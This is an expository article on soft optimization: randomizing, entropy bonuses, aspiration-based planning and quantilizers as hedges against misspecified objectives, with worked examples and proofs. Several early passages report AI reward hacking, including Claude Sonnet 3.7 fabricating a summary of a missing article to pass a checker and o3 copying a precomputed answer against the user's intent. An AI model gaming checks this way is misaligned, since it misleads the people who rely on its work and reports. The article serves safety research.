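# Randomization and policy entropy as a hedge against misspecified objectives

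## What does it mean to randomize against a wrong objective?

An AI system randomizes against a wrong objective when it chooses partly by chance among options that score well, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This hedges against the possibility that the top option ranks first because of a mistake in the scoring. People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a score that captures some of it. A system that is good at raising the score will sometimes raise it in a way nobody wanted. AI safety researchers discuss the idea under names such as soft, mild or limited optimization.

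### Scores that miss the point

The *proxy objective* is the score that designers give the system. The *true objective* is what they want, much of which is unwritten. The *specification error* of an action is its proxy score minus its true value, so it is positive when the score is too high. An *exploit* is an action that scores high on the proxy because of a positive error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking by the same difference, as a proxy reward far above the true reward for some action.

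In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a set of tasks in text files. One file, which should have described an article to summarize, was empty. They told the models in the prompt that a script would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old Anthropic model, found the empty file, read the scoring script and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary passed, but an honest note that the file was empty would presumably have served the designers better. This behavior is called specification gaming or reward hacking, and every model tested showed some form of it in most of the study's eight settings.

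Ignorance of what people want does not fully explain reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model planned to copy the answer that the scoring system had already computed. The evaluators asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. According to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in team experiments with six frontier models, 33% of agents still cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, when told that passing the visible tests was enough.

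A proxy can seem accurate until a system maximizes it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The specification error, which is the proxy score minus the true value, is +0.24 for the rare output and −0.28 and −0.12 for the common ones. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore chooses the worst of the three. Yet the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a designer who tested it on ordinary output would find little wrong.

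### A thousand plans

A slightly bigger toy case shows how randomness could help. An AI system can choose from 1,000 plans, all equally likely before any scoring. The plan with the highest proxy score is an exploit that does 1,000 units of harm, and the other 999 do none.

A maximizer always takes the top plan, so its expected harm is 1,000. If the system instead picks uniformly at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, it has a one in a hundred chance of picking the exploit, and the expected harm falls to 10. Picking from all 1,000 plans lowers it to 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas hard optimization might select from only the bad apples.

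These figures don't measure how useful the chosen plan is. A draw from all 1,000 plans ignores the score, so if most plans achieve nothing, the system usually will too. Drawing from the top 100 is a compromise, and its quality depends on how much worse the typical plan in that group is than the best honest one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimizing less strongly across the board would greatly reduce performance and that the method would not be worth the loss.

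Some vocabulary makes the comparison exact. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (In the toy case there is only one situation, and an action is a whole plan.) The maximizer has a policy too, a dull one with probability 1 on a single plan. *Policy entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. For a policy $\pi$ that gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a)$, it is

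$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a).$$

All entropies here use natural logarithms. A policy that is certain to pick one action has entropy 0, and one that picks uniformly among 100 actions has entropy $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, the maximum for 100 actions. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model, where the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

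Entropy doesn't depend on what the actions are, so a uniform draw from 100 disastrous plans also has entropy 4.61. Many proposals therefore use a *base distribution* $b$, a reference distribution over actions that the agent either draws from or stays close to. In the toy case it is uniform over the 1,000 plans, but in practice it might describe what people do on the same task.

The *density ratio* of an action, $\pi(a)/b(a)$, is how many times more likely the action is under the agent's policy than under the base distribution. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) turns these ratios into a single distance from the base distribution. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the agent's policy:

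$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

For the toy case the numbers come out as follows.

| Policy | Chance of the exploit | Expected harm | Policy entropy | Density ratio of the exploit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top plan | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| Draw from the top 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 4.61 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Draw from all 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 6.91 | 1 | 0 |

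Expected harm is proportional to the density ratio of the exploit. KL divergence grows much more slowly because it is logarithmic. The maximizer does 100 times the expected harm of a draw from the top 100, but its divergence is only three times as large. Entropy and KL divergence add up to 6.91 in every row only because the base distribution is uniform. If the base distribution were drawn from human behavior, a highly random policy could still do things that hardly any person would do.

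### Three ways to randomize

A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by proxy score. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is meant to win money on the stock market but whose objective leaves out the cost of causing a crash. With $q = 0.1$ and a uniform base distribution, a quantilizer is the draw from the top 100 plans. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer reproduces the base distribution at $q = 1$ and approaches a maximizer as $q$ shrinks toward zero. The method protects against a wrong objective by capping every action's density ratio at $1/q$. The cap gives little protection if the base distribution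 is bad, and MIRI concedes that a great deal depends on how designers specify that distribution.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, designers can add an *entropy bonus* to the reward at every step, equal to the policy's entropy times a constant called the *temperature*. A higher temperature gives a more random policy. An agent trained with the bonus tends to learn many routes to a goal, while an ordinary agent learns only one. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the resulting policies withstand some errors in the reward. Unlike quantilization, the bonus puts no fixed cap on the probability of any one action, so if an exploit outscores every alternative by much more than the temperature, the policy will still mostly choose the exploit.

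Developers can also apply this kind of softening after training. In "best-of-N" selection, a system generates N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, tests a soft version with 75 candidates. The soft version spreads the probability of being chosen over several high-scoring candidates, so that no single overestimated score determines the choice.

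A planner can aim for a target instead of maximizing a score. The designer states an *aspiration*, which is a target value or range for an expected total. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. Many plans would meet this goal, and buying an eleventh orange would not meet it any better, so the goal itself creates no pressure toward extremes. The plans or actions that meet such a target, or that reach a threshold score, form the *acceptable set*, and the planner can choose among them at random. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, from a related project called SatisfIA, lists the degree of randomization among the safety criteria that designers might apply without first working out what humans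 value.

### Hedging and exploring

Much of what engineers write about policy entropy concerns exploration rather than hedging against a wrong objective. A system in training has to try different actions to find out what works, and training tends to reduce this variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many standard training algorithms reduce entropy in this way, and that models end up performing better when developers prevent the decline.

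In all of that work, researchers trust the score and use random exploration to raise it, whereas a hedge uses randomness because the score may be wrong. Exploration can even work against hedging, since an agent that explores widely is more likely to find a way to exploit the score. Developers can also turn exploration off after training and keep what it found, but a hedge only works if the system still randomizes when it makes the choice that matters. The two are easy to confuse because the same entropy bonus can serve both purposes, but better performance from a high-entropy training run is not evidence that the trained system resists exploits.

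### The claim and two objections

The argument for hedging rests on a claim by Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". They make the claim only briefly, by analogy with quantilizers, and do not prove it. It is somewhat intuitive, because large-scale harm usually takes effort to cause.

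*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, and a coding agent acting at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to produce a change that anyone accepted. This result only partly supports randomizing as a hedge, because the random policies in the paper's model contain no information about the world or the designer's wishes, whereas a random draw from the top 100 of 1,000 plans still depends on the proxy that selected those 100.

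A random draw can still be catastrophic. In the toy case, the system that draws from the top 100 plans has a 1% chance of doing the full 1,000 units of harm, even though the expected harm is 10. The toy case also favors randomization by assuming only one exploit. If 50 of the top 100 plans were exploits of the same size, the expected harm would be 500. This could plausibly happen because exploits by definition score high, so ranking plans by score puts exploits near the top.

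The other objection is that the entropy bonus is itself something to maximize. An agent that maximizes reward plus bonus is still a maximizer, and the added term may have exploits of its own. Dima and colleagues are wary of this in their own design and advise against letting the maximization of any safety criterion completely determine the action. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* is more permissive. It would rule out maximizing any function of the state or history of the world, but it might allow some constrained maximization of entropy because entropy is a property of the policy. This reasoning seems sound for a single choice but weaker over many steps, because an agent can raise its later entropy by steering toward situations in which more actions score about equally well, which changes the state of the world.

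## Why would a random choice ever beat the best-looking one?

By the ordinary standard of decision theory, a random choice never beats the best-looking one, because an agent with settled beliefs does at least as well by taking its best single action as by choosing at random. Any case for randomizing must therefore drop at least one of the assumptions behind this result.

### No mixture beats its best ingredient

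Let $U(a)$ be the expected true value of action $a$, averaged over everything the agent thinks might be the case, and let $a^*$ be an action with the highest $U$. The expected value of a policy $\pi$ is linear in its probabilities, which means that it is just a weighted average of the values of the actions:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a^*) \;=\; U(a^*).$$

The inequality holds because no $U(a)$ exceeds $U(a^*)$, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. A coin flip between an action worth 10 and an action worth 6 is worth 8 on average. A random choice matches the best action only if every action it might select is tied for best.

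This argument still holds when the designer distrusts the objective, because $U$ is the expected true value rather than the proxy score. A designer who suspects that a plan scores high because of an error should lower that plan's $U$. The agent should then take whichever plan has the highest $U$, with no need to randomize.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that an agent may flip a coin between tied options but never has to. He also points out that an agent that strictly prefers a mixture would rather not know what it is about to do, which is odd because free information should never hurt. Randomizing is also unnecessary for choices made over many steps if the agent can observe the full state of its environment. In that case, as Eysenbach and Levine (2019) note in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, some deterministic policy always maximizes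 expected reward.

People sometimes bring up an exception that has nothing to do with wrong objectives. The proof assumes that the agent can tell its situations apart. Zollman retells a puzzle about a forgetful driver who must turn after the second of two identical barns and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. If she turns at any barn with probability $p$, her expected value is $3p(1-p) + (1-p)^2$, which is not linear in $p$ because the same $p$ applies at both barns. It peaks at 9/8 when $p = 1/4$, while the best deterministic rule, never turning, is worth only 1. *Why Be Random?* makes the general point that a randomizing device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even one that is ideal in every other way.

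Eysenbach and Levine use a similar idea to defend random policies in reinforcement learning. Their agent doesn't know which task its user wants, and it follows the same policy at every attempt until it succeeds. If it believes task $a$ is right with probability $p(a)$ and tries it with probability $\pi(a)$, it needs $\sum_a p(a)/\pi(a)$ attempts on average, which is smallest when $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(a)}$. With two tasks at 90% and 10%, the agent should try them 75% and 25% of the time, and it will need 1.6 attempts on average. An agent that could remember its failures would try the likelier task first and then the other, and would need only 1.1. Randomness makes up for the missing memory, but it is useful only when the agent can easily try again after a wrong attempt, which it can't do after an exploit that does lasting harm.

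### An opponent who sees the policy

Worst-case reasoning drops the assumption of settled beliefs. Suppose actions A and B have proxy scores of 10 and 9, and an opponent can place a single specification error on either one, making its true value 8 lower than its score. The opponent knows the agent's policy but must place the error before the agent draws an action.

An agent that always takes A gets 2, because the opponent puts the error on A, and an agent that always takes B gets 1 for the same reason. Suppose instead that the agent takes A with probability $p$. If the error is on A, the expected true value is $2p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 7p$. If the error is on B, it is $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$. The opponent picks whichever is smaller, so the agent does best when the two are equal, which is at $p = 1/2$, where both are 5.5.

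Flipping a fair coin lowers the average score by half a point, but it also halves the error the agent suffers. The coin does better here because the error is larger than the gap between the scores. If the opponent could place an error of only 0.5, always taking A would guarantee 9.5, while the coin would guarantee 9.25.

If the opponent can wait until after the draw, randomizing no longer protects the agent. The error then affects whichever action the agent has drawn, so A yields 2, B yields 1, and a coin flip between them yields 1.5 on average. The agent should therefore always take A.

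Now suppose the opponent has to move first and places the error at random, on A with probability 9/16 and on B with probability 7/16, and the agent knows these odds. Either action is then worth 5.5. These are the worst odds the agent could face, but it still has no need to randomize, because always taking A earns the same as the coin.

| When the opponent places the error | Best policy | Expected true value |
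|---|---|---|
| Before the agent chooses a policy, at known odds | Either action for certain | 5.5 at the worst odds |
| After seeing the policy but before the draw | A or B with probability 1/2 each | 5.5 |
| After the draw | A for certain | 2 |

Randomizing helps only if the error can depend on the policy but not on the outcome of the random draw. The same is true in games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Zollman notes that a player who flips a coin breaks even on average whatever the other does, while a player who settles on heads risks losing every time. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) also gives a game in which an even mix has a worst-case payoff of zero. But Zollman says that bluffing at random in poker doesn't help against someone who can tell from a player's face that they are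 bluffing.

Formal work on robust rewards builds in the favorable order of moves. Eysenbach and Levine define the agent's problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{r' \in R} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r'(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$, the robust set, contains the reward functions that the opponent may choose from. The average over the agent's draws stands inside the minimum, so the opponent picks a reward function knowing the policy but not what the agent will draw. The quantilizer's worst-case guarantee rests on the same order.

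Specification errors rarely come from malice, and designers usually write the score before the system has a policy. Eysenbach and Levine justify modeling an opponent anyway, because the hostile case bounds how badly the agent can do in a friendlier one. The bound holds, but only on average, so any single draw can still select the flawed action.

The unfavorable order may also be more common than the formal work suggests. A system might draw a plan at random and then maximize the proxy while filling in the details. In doing so, it searches for the proxy's errors within that plan, so much of the damage comes after the draw, when randomizing can't help. The same is true when a person sees what a deployed system has started to do and then feeds it misleading inputs.

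### Raiffa's coin

Economists reached the same question by studying *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which people seem to avoid it. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow and wins if that color comes up.

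Many people bet on white, but no single set of beliefs can justify this. Someone who prefers white to yellow must think that yellow has at most a 49% chance. They must then think that green has at least a 51% chance, which makes green the better bet.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that these people could do better by flipping a coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whichever ball comes out of the unknown urn, the chance that they bet on its color is 50%, which beats the 49% for white.

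Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people respond to this argument. When they offered the coin as a fourth option and gave only the standard description of the bets, 26% chose it and 37% chose white. Among people who first watched a video explaining Raiffa's reasoning, 67% chose the coin. Another group watched both this video and one making the opposite point, that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed, and 55% of them chose the coin and 23% white. Each group had only about 50 people, but the shift is large enough to suggest that many people had not noticed the hedge. The experiment doesn't show whether the hedge is sound, since both videos were accurate.

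The two videos differ in the order of events, as do the versions of the two-action game. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that tossing a coin before the ball's color is settled only postpones the ambiguity, because the person still ends up with a bet on green or a bet on yellow, and each is as ambiguous as before. Saito cites an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler with 35 subjects who liked randomization after the color was settled. About half were indifferent to a coin tossed beforehand, while some of the others liked it and some disliked it.

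Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, puts both views into one formula. Let $C$ be the set of probability assignments that the agent takes seriously, and let $U_p(a)$ be the expected value of action $a$ under assignment $p$. In the notation used here, a random choice $\pi$ is worth

$$V(\pi) = \delta \min_{p \in C} \sum_a \pi(a)\,U_p(a) \;+\; (1-\delta) \sum_a \pi(a) \min_{p \in C} U_p(a).$$

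$\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent believes that its own randomizing removes the uncertainty. Raiffa's argument assumes $\delta = 1$. At $\delta = 0$, a coin flip is never better than the best single bet.

The formula fits the two-action game if $C$ contains every way of dividing the probability of the error between A and B. The term weighted by $\delta$ is the value against an opponent who moves before the draw, and the term weighted by $1-\delta$ is the value against one who waits until after it. The fair coin is worth $5.5\delta + 1.5(1-\delta) = 1.5 + 4\delta$, and always taking A is worth 2, so the coin wins when $\delta$ is above 1/8, which is a low threshold. Saito treats $\delta$ as a matter of personal belief, where either extreme is legitimate, but for an AI system it is closer to a question of fact, because errors either can or can't respond to what the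 system has drawn.

In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) propose another way to mix the two orders. In their model, the person believes that part of the uncertainty is already settled when she acts and the rest will be settled afterward. Randomizing then removes only some of the ambiguity.

An agent that randomizes must also stick to the result. Suppose the coin picks B in the two-action game. B guarantees only 1, A would guarantee 2, and another flip would be worth 5.5, so an agent that still reasons about the worst case will want to flip again. Kuzmics and colleagues list this lack of commitment among the reasons someone might reject Raiffa's argument, and suggest that some of their subjects would value a device that commits for them. A computer program that samples an action and carries it out has this commitment built in, but an agent that can revise its own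 plans may not.

Saito, though, cites a proof by Kuzmics that an ambiguity-averse agent behaves as if it were neutral toward uncertainty if it can randomize, can stick to the result and believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. In the two-action game, for example, the fair coin is also a best choice, tied with A and B, for an agent that believes the error is on A with probability 9/16.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study when a random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one. They work with *risk measures*, rules that reduce a spread of possible losses to one number. If the probabilities are known, deterministic decisions are optimal whenever the risk measure and the set of available decisions are both convex. A set of decisions is convex if the agent can choose any compromise between two options in it. When the probabilities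 are themselves uncertain, which is called ambiguity, they prove that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure meeting a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which randomizing does strictly better than any deterministic decision. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) reviews cases from business, including work on when a retailer can raise its worst-case expected revenue by randomizing which products it offers. These results show that such problems exist, but they don't show that a particular AI system faces one.

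Randomizing is mainly useful for choices that can't be split, such as which of two programs to run. If an agent could put half its effort into A and half into B, with value and error shrinking in proportion, it would get 5.5 for certain. Splitting would then be a better hedge than flipping a coin, and it would work even against an opponent who waits, since there would be no random outcome to wait for.

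### When the top score is still the best bet

A maximizer can disappoint its designers even without an opponent or ambiguity. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates contain independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation figures in 2007.

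It is tempting to conclude that the agent should pick something other than the top option. With ordinary noise that is a mistake. Let the true values $V$ of the actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_V^2$, and let the score be $S = V + \varepsilon$, where the specification error $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The expected true value of an action with score $s$ is then

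$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\; s.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in value. Because it is less than 1, a score overstates how far an action is above average, which is the curse. But the fraction is positive and the same for every action, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value, and the top-scoring action is still the best choice.

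Numbers show how much an agent would lose by randomizing. Take 1,000 actions, with both variances equal to 1.

| Choice | Expected score | Expected true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring action | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Random draw from the top 100 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Random draw from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-looking action falls furthest short of its estimated value, but it is still worth nearly twice as much as a random draw from the top 100. An agent that randomized to avoid this shortfall would make more accurate forecasts but get less value.

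When some actions' scores are noisier than others, the action with the top score may not have the highest expected true value. With $\sigma_V^2 = 1$, an action that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1, while an action that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected true value of 2. The remedy is still to correct the scores and choose the action with the highest corrected score. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how far to pull each score toward the average. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) credits them with the term and describes an independent paper from a year later that used the same kind of analysis.

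Selecting less strongly for high scores works better when errors concentrate among the extreme scores. Suppose that honest actions with a score of 2 are worth 1 on average and honest actions with a score of 4 are worth 2, while every exploit does 100 units of harm. If one in 10,000 of the actions scoring 2 is an exploit, a random action with that score has an expected value of about 0.99. If one in 20 of the actions scoring 4 is an exploit, the expected value is $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 100 = -3.1$, so the higher-scoring action is worse on average. Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do, can have the same effect even if no one designs an exploit.

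### Chance or weaker selection?

In the earlier toy case of 1,000 plans, a random draw from the top 100 cut the expected harm from 1,000 to 10 because it usually missed the exploit at rank 1. A deterministic rule can do that too, and a system that always took the 50th-ranked plan would do no harm at all. If the exploit were instead equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, the draw, the 50th plan and the top plan would all have an expected harm of 10, so chance contributes nothing in either case.

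The answer changes if somebody can learn the rule and respond to it. Someone who knew the system always takes the 50th plan could plant the exploit there, and the harm would be 1,000 again. If the system instead drew at random from the top 100, that person could cause an expected harm of only 10.

Even against such an opponent, the protection comes from being unpredictable, and rolling a die is only one way to do that. Zollman describes a simplified poker game, analyzed by Bellman and Blackwell in 1949, in which both players hold cards numbered between 0 and 1 and only one of the cards is face up. If the visible card is 0.5, the player with the hidden card should bluff with half of the losing hands. That player could toss a coin to decide, or bluff exactly when the hidden card is below 0.25. The opponent can't see the card, and so can't tell the two methods apart. An AI system with a deterministic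 rule would have the same protection for as long as the rule stayed secret.

Rolling a die has one advantage over hand-picking a "typical" plan. Any rule for choosing the typical plan, such as taking the shortest of the top 100, might favor plans with errors, whereas a die roll is independent of everything the designers have overlooked. The statistician R. A. Fisher recommended randomizing for this reason when testing whether a woman could taste if the milk had gone into a cup before the tea. Presenting the cups in random order kept her from picking up on cues that the experimenter had missed. A designer can get the same independence by rolling the die once, in advance, and using that rank every time.

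We can therefore test any method of randomizing by comparing the random agent with a deterministic one that always takes a typical action from the same set, picked without regard to the score. If the deterministic agent is equally safe, the protection comes from selecting less strongly for high scores, and the method should be judged by how well it avoids the extreme scores where errors are concentrated. Flaws present in a reward function before training don't change in response to the policy, so a fixed typical action should guard against them about as well as a random one. Randomness may give additional protection against users who probe a deployed system for weaknesses, because they do respond to its policy.

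## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution does at most $1/q$ times as much harm in expectation as sampling from the whole distribution. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of. They only need to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

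### A cap on every action

Let $b(a)$ be the base distribution's probability of action $a$, and let $S(a)$ be the action's proxy score. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest, with ties in any order, and let $B(a)$ be the total base probability of the actions ranked above $a$. Taylor's quantilizer follows the policy

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} b(a)/q & \text{if } B(a)+b(a) \le q,\\ (q-B(a))/q & \text{if } B(a) < q < B(a)+b(a),\\ 0 & \text{if } B(a) \ge q. \end{cases}$$

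The quantilizer keeps the top-scoring part of the base distribution, up to a total probability of $q$, and divides by $q$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The middle line handles an action that straddles the cutoff. Suppose $q = 0.1$ and four actions, from best score to worst, have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. The top action gets $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. Only 0.05 of the second action's 0.10 fits above the cutoff, so it also gets $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, and the other two get 0.

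The guarantee rests on a short lemma:

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{b(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The top line of the definition gives $b(a)/q$, and the bottom line gives 0. In the middle line, $q$ is less than $B(a)+b(a)$, so $q - B(a)$ is less than $b(a)$, and dividing by $q$ gives a value less than $b(a)/q$. With $q = 0.1$, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. In the example, the top action becomes ten times as likely and the next one five times.

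The lemma answers an old objection to *satisficing*, which means settling for any action that reaches some minimum score. A satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do the job, since that would be a very effective way to reach the minimum. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this. If the people described by the base distribution almost never hand a task to an unrestrained maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer will almost never do so either, because it will do so at most ten times as often as they do.

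A designer who can sample from the base distribution can build an approximate quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions, scoring them all and picking one at random from the best 100. A smaller $q$ requires more samples, and finding a one-in-a-million action takes about a million. A system that searched directly for high scores would be faster, but the cap would no longer hold automatically.

### A bound on any cost

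Let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, such as money lost or the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing. By the lemma,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.1$, the toy case of 1,000 plans meets this bound exactly, because the expected harm was 10 for a draw from the top 100 and 1 for a draw from all 1,000. The version with 50 exploits in the top 100 meets it too.

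The quantilizer's expected harm reaches the bound only when all the harm lies in the part of the distribution it keeps. If all 1,000 plans did one unit of harm each, the quantilizer would also do one unit, well below the bound of 10. High-scoring plans may well be the harmful ones, though, so designers shouldn't count on the harm falling below the bound.

The guarantee applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each of $n$ decisions separately, the cap on a whole sequence of actions weakens to $1/q^n$.

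### Why the best guarantee needs a random draw

A $q$-quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's, for any non-negative cost function. Taylor proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy score.

To see why, suppose a policy $\pi$ breaks the cap by giving some action $a^*$ a probability above $b(a^*)/q$. An opponent who knows the policy can make $a^*$ the only costly action, with a cost of $1/b(a^*)$. The base distribution's expected cost is then exactly 1, but the policy's is $\pi(a^*)/b(a^*)$, which is more than $1/q$. So a policy that meets the demand must obey the cap on every action. Among policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score, because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

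A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action, so its density ratio is $1/b(a)$. In the toy case this is 1,000 whether the agent always takes the top plan or always takes the 50th. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a base probability of zero and the ratio has no bound. Carey notes that this also undermines a popular compromise, in which an agent picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human demonstrations, because the agent still puts all its probability on one action.

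When the flaws in a score are already in place, a fixed, typical action can still be as safe as a random one, because the opponent in the proof only represents the designer's ignorance of which actions are harmful.

### How small should $q$ be?

A smaller $q$ brings a higher expected score but a weaker bound on cost. To compare the two, suppose that the proxy is wrong by at most $k$ on average under the base distribution, counting overestimates and underestimates alike as positive amounts. The lemma then limits how much the quantilizer can lose to overestimates, and if $V(a)$ is the true value,

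$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[S] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The following figures assume that scores under the base distribution are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that $k = 0.05$, and that doing nothing is worth 0.

| $q$ | Expected score | Largest expected loss, $k/q$ | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
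| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The best $q$ is close to 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 adds less than one unit of score but multiplies the possible loss by ten. If $k$ were above about 0.40, no value of $q$ would guarantee a positive result, so an agent that cared about the worst case should do nothing.

That calculation assumes the errors fall in the worst possible place. A quantilizer's performance depends on which plans rank near the top. Suppose that the five highest-scoring of 1,000 plans are exploits worth −100 each, the next 95 are legitimate plans worth 10 each, and the other 900 are worth nothing. A draw from the top five is worth −100, and a draw from the top ten is worth −45 on average. A draw from the top 100 averages 4.5, while a draw from the top 500 averages only 0.9 because it usually picks a useless plan. If all of the top 100 plans were exploits,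 the average would be negative at every $q$.

An agent could instead choose at random among the actions that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This rule excludes mediocre actions when many good ones score almost as high as the best. It is riskier when exploits score far above all legitimate actions, because the exploits may be the only actions within 10%.

Designers can also make exploits less likely by making the task easy to do as intended. If a machine's score stops rising once it has made one paperclip, and wire and pliers are within reach, many ordinary plans will earn the top score, and exploits should be a small share of the plans that do.

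### Hidden gains and hidden losses

Carey extends Taylor's results to proxies that can be wrong in either direction. The true value is $V(a) = S(a) + h(a)$, where the *hidden reward* $h(a)$ is the specification error with its sign reversed. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the hidden reward averages at least $-k$ under it, because people's behavior should reflect even what they leave out of the score. For example, someone who forgets to mention a vase will still rarely knock it over while cleaning.

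This assumption is weaker than the one behind the table above, because it limits only the net error. Large hidden gains could offset a demonstrator's equally large hidden losses. An agent's guarantee therefore depends on how high and how low the hidden reward can go.

Suppose first that hidden reward never exceeds some limit $M$ but can be arbitrarily negative. Then $M - h(a)$ is never negative, so the bound on cost applies to it, and rearranging gives

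$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[S] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,M.$$

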